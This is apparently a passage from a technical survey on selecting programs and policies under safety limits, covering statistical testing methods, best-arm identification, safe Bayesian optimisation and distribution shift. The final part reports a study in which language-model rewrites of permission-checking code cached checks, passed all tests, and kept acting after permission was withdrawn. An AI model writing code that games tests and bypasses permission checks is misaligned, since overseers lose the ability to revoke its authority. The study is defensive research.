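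Programs that fit the same examples can differ in quality. In *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, Li and Ellis (2024) had a language model write many programs for each of a set of text-editing tasks, then picked one at random from those that fitted the examples. The chosen program was right on all the held-out inputs in 82% of tasks, and at least one right program was available in 88%. Perfect ranking would have gained 6 percentage points, and the other 12% of tasks needed a better search.

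A traditional way to choose is to prefer the simplest program. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, restate the classical argument for this. Suppose some program of length $L$, written with an alphabet of $|\Sigma|$ symbols, gives the right answer on every input. Try programs in order of length and return the first one that fits $m$ random examples. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, its error rate on new inputs from the same source is at most

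$$\frac{L \log|\Sigma| + \log(2L^2/\delta)}{m}.$$

There are few short programs, so a bad one is unlikely to fit many examples by luck. With 64 possible symbols, 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the upper limit on the error rate for new examples from the same distribution is about 5% if the right program has 10 symbols and about 9% if it has 20.

This guarantee does not extend to longer inputs. Suppose the task is to decide whether the first half of a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, and every example has 10 bits. A program that counts the 1s in the first five bits fits all the examples, and so does one that works out the length and halves it. The first program is shorter, but it is wrong for strings of 20 bits. Choosing the simpler program works better in the shelves example, where Scan is simpler than Eight because it has no rule for giving up.

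In practice, short programs that work on small problems often work on larger ones. Singhal and colleagues gave language models 100 examples, had them propose up to five programs, and kept the one with the fewest errors on another 100. In one experiment, all the examples had length 10 and the tests went up to length 100. On two tasks, finding a fixed pattern and checking whether three particular bits contain an odd number of 1s, the chosen programs worked at every length tested. Neural networks trained on the same examples fell to about 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. The selection step never used a longer input, so the programs' success at longer lengths came from their form, and perhaps from the language model's tendency to write code that does not depend on length.

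### Letting the new inputs narrow the choice

A designer may have the large inputs but not their correct outputs. *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (Lee, Koo and colleagues, 2025) uses such inputs to choose among programs. In one of its tasks, the example turns "Conger, Minnesota(MN)" into "State: Minnesota". A program that keeps only the last word before the bracket fits this example, and so does one that keeps everything between the comma and the bracket. Given "Princeton, New Jersey(NJ)", the first returns "State: Jersey" and the second returns "State: New Jersey". This disagreement shows that the example is not enough to choose between the programs, even when the correct output is unknown.

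Their system, SYNTRA, works like this:

1. A language model writes a pool of programs, and SYNTRA discards those that do not fit the known examples.
2. It runs the remaining programs on all the new inputs and treats programs with identical outputs as one candidate.
3. It picks the input whose answer will eliminate the most candidates in the worst case.
4. A language model, usually a stronger one, gets the candidates' outputs for that input and chooses the one that seems right.
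5. SYNTRA eliminates every candidate that gave a different output, and repeats from stage 3 until one is left.

Suppose six candidates remain. On one input, three give one output and three give another, so either answer eliminates three. On another input, five agree and one differs, so the answer may eliminate only one. SYNTRA therefore queries the first input. If every query halves the pool, five queries reduce 32 candidates to one, regardless of the number of inputs.

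Lee and colleagues tested this on tasks where the pool contained both right and wrong candidates. The table shows the share of tasks with every output correct.

| Method | Text editing | Python programming | One-dimensional visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random program that fits the examples | 66.6% | 70.6% | 24.0% |
| Language model predicts every output itself | 85.7% | 59.7% | 41.9% |
| SYNTRA | 93.3% | 85.9% | 71.8% |

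On the Python tasks, the language model did worse than a random fitting program when it had to produce every answer, but it was good enough to choose between programs. To choose, it had to answer only 164 questions instead of 1,490, and each came with a list of possible answers.

The chosen programs also did well on inputs that SYNTRA had not used to select them. On the Python tasks, accuracy on ten such inputs rose as SYNTRA used more inputs for selection. With 20 or more selection inputs, it was close to the accuracy on the selection inputs themselves.

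These gains require a correct program in the pool. SYNTRA raised accuracy from 72.7% to 82.5% on the full set of text-editing tasks, including those where the pool had no correct program, and from 64.8% to 72.4% on the Python tasks. One wrong answer can also permanently eliminate the correct program. If each answer is right 95% of the time, three answers will all be right only about 86% of the time.

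Lee and colleagues did not test whether the method still works when the new inputs are much larger than the examples. A language model can easily identify "New Jersey" as a state, but it may be much less accurate at picking which of two lists of 10,000 numbers is correct. A designer could ask it about the smallest input for which the candidate programs give different outputs. For Scan and Eight, that is a row of nine shelves, which is still easy to check by hand. A predicted output can justify ranking one program above another, but it cannot replace a proof of safety.

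### Extending the best small policy

Sometimes a designer can calculate the best policy for a small problem exactly but has no policy for a large one. Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *1–2–3–Go!*, build a policy for the large problem from solutions to small ones. They solve one or a few small Markov decision processes, list the best action in each state that the best policy can reach, and fit a decision tree to the list. The tree uses quantities such as "position in the block", which also exist in larger versions of the problem, so it can choose actions there too.

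In the paper's main example, a run has to pass through $k$ blocks. Leaving any block except the last one leads to a dead end half of the time, so the best possible chance of success is $0.5^{k-1}$, which is 100% for $k = 1$ and about 0.1% for $k = 11$. But for every $k$, the best decisions are to move forward within a block and then leave it. The tree learned from $k = 1$ is therefore optimal at every size, even though its success rate on that small problem is a poor predictor of its success rate on larger ones.

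On standard benchmarks, the trees were close to the best possible in 13 of 21 cases. The table shows one success and three cases that failed when the problem changed. In the philosophers' problem, people sitting in a circle share one fork with each neighbour and need two forks to eat.

| What the policy tries to achieve | Version of the problem | Tree | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest chance that some philosopher eats | 34 philosophers | 1.00 | 1.00 |
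| Highest chance that all stations on a network send without a collision | 3 stations | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| | 5 stations | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Lowest chance that Pac-Man is caught | 5 steps | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| | 25 steps | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| | 200 steps | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Highest chance of success for a Mars rover | $x = 0.01$ | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| | $x = 0.89$ | 0.20 | 0.67 |

The tree for the philosophers was learned from a table of four. It also works for larger tables because one philosopher has to eat and the others hardly matter. The network task needs every station to succeed, and a tree learned from two and three stations cannot account for a fourth. When the task on the same network was instead to minimize the chance that at least one station gets its message through, the tree matched the best value with three and with five stations, because the first few stations were enough.

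A policy that is safe over a short time horizon can be unsafe over a longer one. In Pac-Man, a policy that is as safe as possible for 5 steps may run into a corner where the ghosts catch it on step 20, because the 5-step problem doesn't penalise that. In the rover problem, $x$ is a probability in the model. Changing $x$ changes which actions are best, but the decision tree tests only the state, so it makes the same choices for every $x$. Increasing the rover problem's size parameter from 1 to 21,000 did not harm performance.

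Some of these failures were already visible on small problems. The network tree fell well short on the version with three stations, which was one of the two versions used to build it. A designer could have noticed this by comparing the tree with the exact solutions it came from. The Pac-Man tree's failure was not visible at 5 steps, where the tree performed as well as possible.

Once the tree fixes every choice, only chance remains, so calculating how often the policy succeeds is much easier than finding the best policy. Azeem and colleagues calculated this exactly in all but four cases, for which they used simulated runs. For six stations, where the best value is unknown, the tree succeeded about 1% of the time, while a method that samples many policies found one that succeeded 21% of the time. The designer can therefore reject the tree without knowing how good the best policy is.

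## How should limited tests be divided between safety and performance?

A designer who can neither prove safety nor calculate performance exactly must estimate both from tests. Testing takes time or money, so each test of one candidate's safety leaves fewer tests for measuring another's performance. The plan that needs the fewest tests rules out each losing candidate by showing either that it is unsafe or that it performs worse than the winner, whichever takes fewer tests. Only the winner needs evidence of both safety and performance, so the designer does not have to settle every candidate's safety first.

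In this section, a candidate counts as safe if its average level of violations stays under a limit, as in *CSPO*. Such a candidate may still fail on a rare event that the tests missed.

### Ruling out each candidate the cheaper way

*Best-arm identification* is the problem of finding the candidate with the highest average performance using as few noisy tests as possible. *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility* (Cai and Kandasamy, 2025) adds safety constraints. Each test measures either one candidate's performance or its violation level on one constraint, with random noise of standard deviation 1. A candidate is safe if all its violation levels are below 0.5. The goal is to identify the best-performing safe candidate with an error probability of at most $\delta$.

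The average of $n$ tests is typically off by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so telling apart two values that differ by $g$ takes on the order of $1/g^2$ tests. This gives each candidate two difficulty terms:

- The *safety difficulty* $\theta$ is 1 divided by the squared distance between the violation level and the limit. With several constraints, a safe candidate's terms add up, because every constraint needs checking. For an unsafe candidate, only the worst violation counts, because one is enough to reject it.
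- The *performance difficulty* $\phi$ is 1 divided by the squared gap between the candidate's performance and that of the best safe candidate. For the best safe candidate itself, the gap is to the second-best safe one, and $\phi$ is 0 if there is no other. If a candidate outperforms the best safe one, $\phi$ is infinite, because only its safety can rule it out.

A safe loser contributes $\phi$ to the total difficulty $H$, an unsafe loser contributes the smaller of $\theta$ and $\phi$, and the winner contributes both. Cai and Kandasamy prove that, with normally distributed noise, any method with this error guarantee needs an expected number of tests of at least

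$$2H \log\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}.$$

Suppose there are four candidates and one constraint:

| Candidate | Performance | Violation level | $\theta$ | $\phi$ | Contribution to $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.70 | 0.30 | 25 | 6.25 | 31.25 (both) |
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 11.1 | infinite | 11.1 (safety) |
| B | 0.30 | 0.49 | 10,000 | 6.25 | 6.25 (performance) |
| C | 0.68 | 0.90 | 6.25 | 2,500 | 6.25 (safety) |

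Here $H$ is about 54.9, so with $\delta = 0.05$ the bound is about 233 tests.

A designer who settles every candidate's safety first has to find out whether B's violation level of 0.49 is really below 0.5. That alone has a difficulty of 10,000, about 180 times $H$. Once the winner has passed its own safety tests, the answer makes no difference because B performs so badly. If the winner had turned out to be unsafe, though, B would have been the best safe candidate, and the designer would have had to run the tests to confirm that B was safe.

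Testing performance first wastes tests on C instead. A performs best but fails its safety tests and is eliminated. The designer must then distinguish the eventual winner from C, whose performance differs by only 0.02, so the difficulty is 2,500 for each of the two programs. A safety test would have eliminated C at a difficulty of 6.25.

Cai and Kandasamy give an example that involves both problems, based on a trial of an arthritis drug. The task is to find the most effective dose that keeps the chance of any adverse event below 50% and the chance of an infection below 25%.

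| Dose | Effective | Any adverse event | Infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mg | 34.0% | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| 75 mg | 46.9% | 61.2% | 18.4% |
| 150 mg | 46.5% | 46.5% | 20.9% |
| 300 mg | 53.7% | 61.0% | 29.3% |
| Placebo | 36.0% | 58.0% | 16.0% |

If these figures are the true rates, only 150 mg meets both limits. Separating it from 75 mg by effectiveness has a difficulty of 62,500, while showing that 75 mg causes too many adverse events has a difficulty of about 80. For 25 mg, effectiveness is the easier test, with a difficulty of 64 compared with about 2,800 for adverse events. Proving that 150 mg is safe accounts for about 80% of $H$ and is necessary however the tests are divided.

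### A method that does not know the difficulties in advance

The bound describes a tester who already knows which route is cheaper for each candidate. A real tester has to find out along the way. Cai and Kandasamy's algorithm repeats these steps:

1. List the candidates whose performance could still be the highest, given the uncertainty in the results so far.
2. From this list, test the performance of the candidate with the highest average and of its strongest rival, the one whose performance could plausibly be highest.
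3. If the safety of either candidate is still undecided, also test the constraint that it seems most likely to break.
4. Discard every candidate that is clearly unsafe, or clearly worse than a candidate that has already proved safe.
5. Stop when one candidate is clearly ahead of all the others that remain and has proved safe.

As $\delta$ shrinks, the number of tests the algorithm uses matches the lower bound up to constant and logarithmic factors. The next table compares the algorithm with three alternatives on problems with five candidates and three constraints. Each figure is the number of tests a method uses relative to the algorithm.

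| Problem | Safety first | Performance first | Every test on a candidate at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the losers perform better but are unsafe | 0.58 | 3.09 | 1.77 |
| All the losers are safe but perform worse | 3.13 | 0.84 | 1.98 |
| Mixed | 4.00 | 3.47 | 2.78 |

Every method found the right candidate, so they differed only in how many tests they used. A designer who knows that the strong performers are mostly unsafe can save 42% of the tests by checking safety first. Without that knowledge, choosing a fixed order is risky, because the wrong one took about three times as many tests.

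### Picking from a list spoils an ordinary safety test

Testing many candidates gives unsafe ones more chances to pass by luck, as does retesting after each failure. If 20 unsafe candidates each have a 5% chance of passing in independent tests, at least one passes about 64% of the time. A designer who picks a candidate that passed therefore cannot claim 95% confidence that it is safe.

Ranking candidates by measured risk does not help, because the one with the lowest measured risk may rank first by chance, especially when data are scarce, as Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) point out in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*. Cai and Kandasamy address this by dividing $\delta$ among all the quantities their algorithm estimates.

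Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, give a general method for a fixed list of $N$ candidates:

1. Run each candidate on a random sample of $m$ inputs that played no part in building the list, and record its average loss $\hat{R}$, such as the share of inputs on which it breaks the rule.
2. Calculate a *p-value* for each candidate. This is an upper limit on the chance of measuring a risk this low if the true risk were above the permitted level $\alpha$.
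3. Admit the candidates whose p-values are small enough after a correction for the length of the list. The simplest, the *Bonferroni correction*, requires a p-value of at most $\delta / N$.
4. Choose any admitted candidate.

For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid p-value when $\hat{R}$ is below $\alpha$:

$$p = e^{-2m(\alpha - \hat{R})^2}.$$

With 5,000 inputs, a limit of 0.05 and a measured risk of 0.02, the exponent is $-2 \times 5{,}000 \times 0.03^2 = -9$, so $p$ is about 0.00012. With $\delta = 0.05$, this candidate passes if the list has at most 405 candidates. For example, it passes on a list of 100, where the threshold is 0.0005, but not on a list of 1,000, where the threshold is 0.00005.

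The choice of formula matters as much as the length of the list. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a p-value that is tighter than Hoeffding's because it accounts for low failure rates varying less. On a list of 1,000, a candidate can pass with a measured risk of up to about 1.9% under Hoeffding's formula and up to about 3.7% under the tighter one.

With probability at least $1 - \delta$, all admitted candidates meet the limit simultaneously. The guarantee therefore holds however the designer chooses among them, even if the designer ranks them by performance on the same data that admitted them. This is a statistical counterpart to computing a set of safe permissions and then optimising within it, except that the admitted set will usually leave out some safe candidates.

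The guarantee does not cover the chosen candidate's performance score. Suppose 50 admitted candidates all succeed 70% of the time, and each is scored on 400 independent tests. The highest score will be about 75% by chance. Testing the chosen candidate on a fresh sample would give an unbiased estimate of its success rate.

### Testing in a fixed order

The Bonferroni correction divides $\delta$ by the number of candidates $N$, so a long list makes each test strict. *Fixed sequence testing* avoids this division. The designer orders the candidates before looking at the test data, then tests each in turn at the full level $\delta$ and stops at the first failure.

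This works because the procedure can admit an unsafe candidate only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test. The chance of that is at most $\delta$, no matter how many candidates come after it.

The candidates that fixed sequence testing admits depend on the order in which they are tested. Suppose four candidates, in testing order, have p-values of 0.001, 0.03, 0.2 and 0.0001, and $\delta = 0.05$. Fixed sequence testing admits the first two, stops at the third, and never tests the fourth, which has the strongest evidence of safety. The Bonferroni correction, with a threshold of 0.0125, admits the first and fourth. A compromise is to start at several points in the order and divide $\delta$ among them.

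*Pareto Testing*, which Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, introduced, uses part of the data to find a good order. A candidate is on the *Pareto front* if no other candidate beats it on every measure. The method has four stages:

1. Split the test data into two parts. Use the first to measure risk and performance, and keep only the candidates on the Pareto front.
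2. Order these candidates by their p-values on the first part, starting with those that seem safest.
3. Run fixed sequence testing on the second part.
4. Choose the best performer among the candidates that passed.

If there are several limits, a candidate's p-value is the largest of its p-values for the separate limits, because a candidate that breaks any one limit is unsafe.

Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues applied Pareto Testing to a language model with three settings that save computation by skipping parts of the text, layers of the network or units within a layer. From 6,480 combinations of these settings, they had to choose one that kept the loss of accuracy below a limit and used as little computation as possible. With $\delta = 0.1$, the Bonferroni correction would require a p-value of at most about 0.000015, while Pareto Testing requires one of at most 0.1.

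Across five text-classification tasks, Pareto Testing found settings that needed less computation than those found by the other methods that offer a guarantee. Like Pareto Testing, one of those methods used half of the data to order the candidates, but it ordered them only by p-value, so it ignored differences in computation between settings with similar accuracy. Methods that picked the setting that needed the least computation among those that seemed to meet the limit violated it more than 10% of the time on the task where the paper compares violations.

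Much of the Pareto front may still be useless, because some candidates are too cautious for anyone to choose and others have almost no chance of passing. In *Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization*, Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2023) therefore calculate in advance which measured risks are likely to pass, given the amount of data, and search for candidates in that range.

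### One candidate, one safety test

In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) call a learning algorithm *Seldonian* if its chance of returning a solution that breaks the user's rule is at most $\delta$. Their example algorithm for regression splits the data into two parts. It uses the first to choose the candidate with the best predicted performance among those it expects to pass a safety test, and the second only to run that test. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

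If the same data were used to choose a candidate and to test it, the search could settle on one that looks safe only by chance, and that candidate would then pass the test. Thomas and colleagues show that if an algorithm tests $N$ candidates on the same data at level $\delta$ and may return any that passes, its chance of returning an unsafe one can be as high as $N\delta$, up to a maximum of 1. A designer who responds to "No Solution Found" by testing another candidate on the same safety data brings this problem back.

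Splitting the inputs leaves fewer for the safety test, but testing fewer candidates can more than make up for that. For example, the candidate with a measured risk of 0.02 had a p-value of 0.00012 on all 5,000 inputs, which was too high for a list of 1,000 candidates. With half of the inputs, its p-value rises to $e^{-4.5}$, or about 0.011, but it passes if it is the only candidate tested, because the threshold is then 0.05. For a list of 100, it passes with or without splitting, and testing the whole list has the advantage that other candidates may pass too.

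Thomas and colleagues also simulated the choice of insulin doses for a person with type 1 diabetes. An ordinary learning algorithm often proposed policies that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalized low blood sugar. Their own algorithm never proposed such a policy in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial policy with three to six months of data. It used approximate statistical bounds, which need less data than Hoeffding's inequality but do not strictly guarantee the error rate.

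"No Solution Found" is acceptable only if there is something else to use. *SNPL* (2025) describes a version with several safety measures that returns to the existing policy if any of them fails the test. This makes sense as long as the existing policy is still safe.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

The p-values above assume that the designer fixed the number of tests in advance. A designer who checks after every test and stops at the first good result gives each unsafe candidate many chances to pass by luck. Farzaneh and Simeone describe a different measure of evidence, the *e-process*, which remains valid no matter when the designer stops testing.

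An e-process works like a series of bets that the candidate is safe. Suppose the limit on failures is 5%. The designer starts with 1 point, multiplies it by 1.025 after each pass and multiplies it by 0.525 after each failure. If the true failure rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is

$$0.95 \times 1.025 + 0.05 \times 0.525 = 1.$$

A higher failure rate lowers the average further, so an unsafe candidate's points do not grow on average. The chance that they ever reach 20 is at most 1 in 20. If they reach 20, the designer can stop testing and admit the candidate with 95% confidence.

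A candidate that never fails needs 122 tests to reach the required confidence, and one that fails 2% of the time needs about 265 on average. A fixed test that requires 59 straight passes gives the same confidence with fewer tests, but a candidate that fails 2% of the time has only about a 30% chance of passing it.

For a list of 100 candidates, the Bonferroni correction raises the target from 20 points to 2,000. An adaptive version of Learn then Test uses the points so far to decide which candidate to test next. Like Cai and Kandasamy's algorithm, it can stop testing candidates that are doing badly.

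### When the tests themselves can do harm

So far, a failed safety test has only used up one test. In a trial with patients, testing an unsafe dose can also injure someone, so the designer has to keep every test safe and can't try a candidate just to see whether it breaks the limit.

*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) presents StageOpt for this situation. StageOpt needs at least one setting known to be safe and a limit on how quickly safety can change between nearby settings. It uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the value at untested settings and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction.

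In the first stage, StageOpt expands the region it can show to be safe. Suppose an electrical treatment has a comfort score that must not fall below 0, and raising the current by 1 unit never lowers the score by more than 2. If tests show that the score is at least 6 at a current of 10, every current from 10 to 13 must be safe. A test at 13 might then show a score of at least 4, which would extend the safe range to 15. At each step, StageOpt tests the most uncertain setting among those that could enlarge the region.

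In the second stage, StageOpt searches for the best performance inside the safe region. The guarantees for both stages hold with high probability, provided the assumptions about smoothness are right. StageOpt finds the best setting it can reach through safe tests, which may not be the best safe setting. For example, if currents from 20 to 25 are also safe but those from 16 to 19 are not, it cannot get to the higher range.

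Sui and colleagues used StageOpt to choose electrical stimulation of the spinal cord for patients with spinal injuries. The algorithm explored a larger safe region than expert physicians did and found a better setting. Separate stages also suit treatments where safety and benefit need different measurements. For instance, staff may only need to ask the patient about comfort in the first stage.

StageOpt is a safety-first method, so it can waste tests mapping the safe limits of settings that perform badly, like a designer who insists on settling B's safety. *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2021) makes this criticism and adds that methods of this type do not show when they have found the best option.

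They study a choice between several drugs whose safe doses are unknown. In their simplest model, both benefit and side effects rise in proportion to the dose. Let $r_i$ be drug $i$'s benefit per unit of side effects, $r_*$ the same ratio for the best drug, and $\Delta_i$ the difference between the two drugs' largest safe benefits. If nothing except side effects limits the dose, the lower bound on the number of tests grows with the sum, over all the other drugs, of

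$$\frac{1 + r_*^2 + r_i^2}{\Delta_i^2}.$$

Suppose the best drug has a ratio of 2, the only other drug has a ratio of 1, and the limit on side effects is 1 unit. The largest safe benefits are 2 and 1, so the term is $(1 + 4 + 1)/1 = 6$. Comparing the benefits accounts for 1 of the 6, and finding the safe limits accounts for the other 5.

This bound applies even to a tester who may use any safe dose from the start. A tester who has to begin with doses already known to be safe may need more tests. In a related model, Shang, Barlier and colleagues (2023) find in *Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification* that their algorithm needs extra tests for an initial phase in which it uses only settings already known to be safe.

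### When the tests come from the wrong domain

All these guarantees hold only for the distribution of inputs that the tests came from. Suppose a program fails on 1% of small problems and 11% of large ones. If 10% of the test problems are large, its failure rate is 2%, and with enough tests it will pass a 5% limit. If 60% of the problems in use are large, its failure rate in use is 7%, which is over the limit even though the test result was correct for the test problems' mix.

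If the designer knows the mix of problems in both testing and use, *importance weighting* can correct for the difference. Each test result gets a weight equal to how common that kind of problem is in use, divided by how common it was in testing. Large problems get a weight of $0.6/0.1 = 6$ and small ones get $0.4/0.9$, or about 0.44. The weighted failure rate then estimates the true 7%.

The correction makes the data less informative, so 5,000 tests with these weights give about as much precision as 1,320 tests from the target domain would. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) warns that large weights may require larger samples. Weighting cannot correct for a kind of problem that never appeared in the tests.

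Reweighting can work well when the shift is known or easy to learn. In an experiment with robot data, *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) calculated ranges meant to contain the true outcome 90% of the time. As the target distribution moved away from the one used for calibration, the share of outcomes within these ranges fell from 90.2% to 55.0%. Reweighting with ratios learned from data brought it back to 90.9%. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) allows for shifts caused by a change of policy, but the designer must also be able to quantify them.

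A safer option is to save some tests from the target domain for the final safety check. Fixed sequence testing is valid for any order, so the designer can use plentiful results from small problems to order the candidates. With a 5% limit and $\delta = 0.05$, a candidate then passes if it has no failures on 59 target inputs, and the same 59 inputs can be used for every candidate. With the Bonferroni correction, each of 100 candidates would need to have no failures on 149 inputs.

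If performance on small problems is a poor predictor of performance on large ones, the candidates will be ordered poorly and the designer may miss the best one. The chance of admitting an unsafe candidate still cannot exceed $\delta$. Some of the large problems that dynamic validation generates could serve as the final tests, but only if the designer does not use them for selection.

The safety rule can change as well as the inputs. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models repeatedly rewrote programs that must check for permission before acting. Some rewrites saved time by storing the answer and checking again only when a local version number changed, and these passed every test. Zhang and colleagues then introduced permissions that somebody else could withdraw without changing that number, and these programs kept acting after permission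 was withdrawn.

When the system chose programs by their old scores, it kept using an unsafe program in 22 of the experiment's 48 runs, although a correct one was available every time. When it retested the stored programs and updated their scores, it chose a correct program in all 48. On a separate set of tests with new combinations of events, 3 of these 48 choices were still unsafe, compared with 25 when the system used the old scores.

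Testers also need a plan for what to run when a program fails. In 14 cases in another experiment, the program in use and both proposed replacements all failed. Returning to the original, correct program restored safety in all 14 cases, while keeping the current program restored it in none. A fallback should be retested after a change, because some programs that had passed the old tests failed the new ones. If no available program passes, Zhang and colleagues recommend pausing the system until one does.
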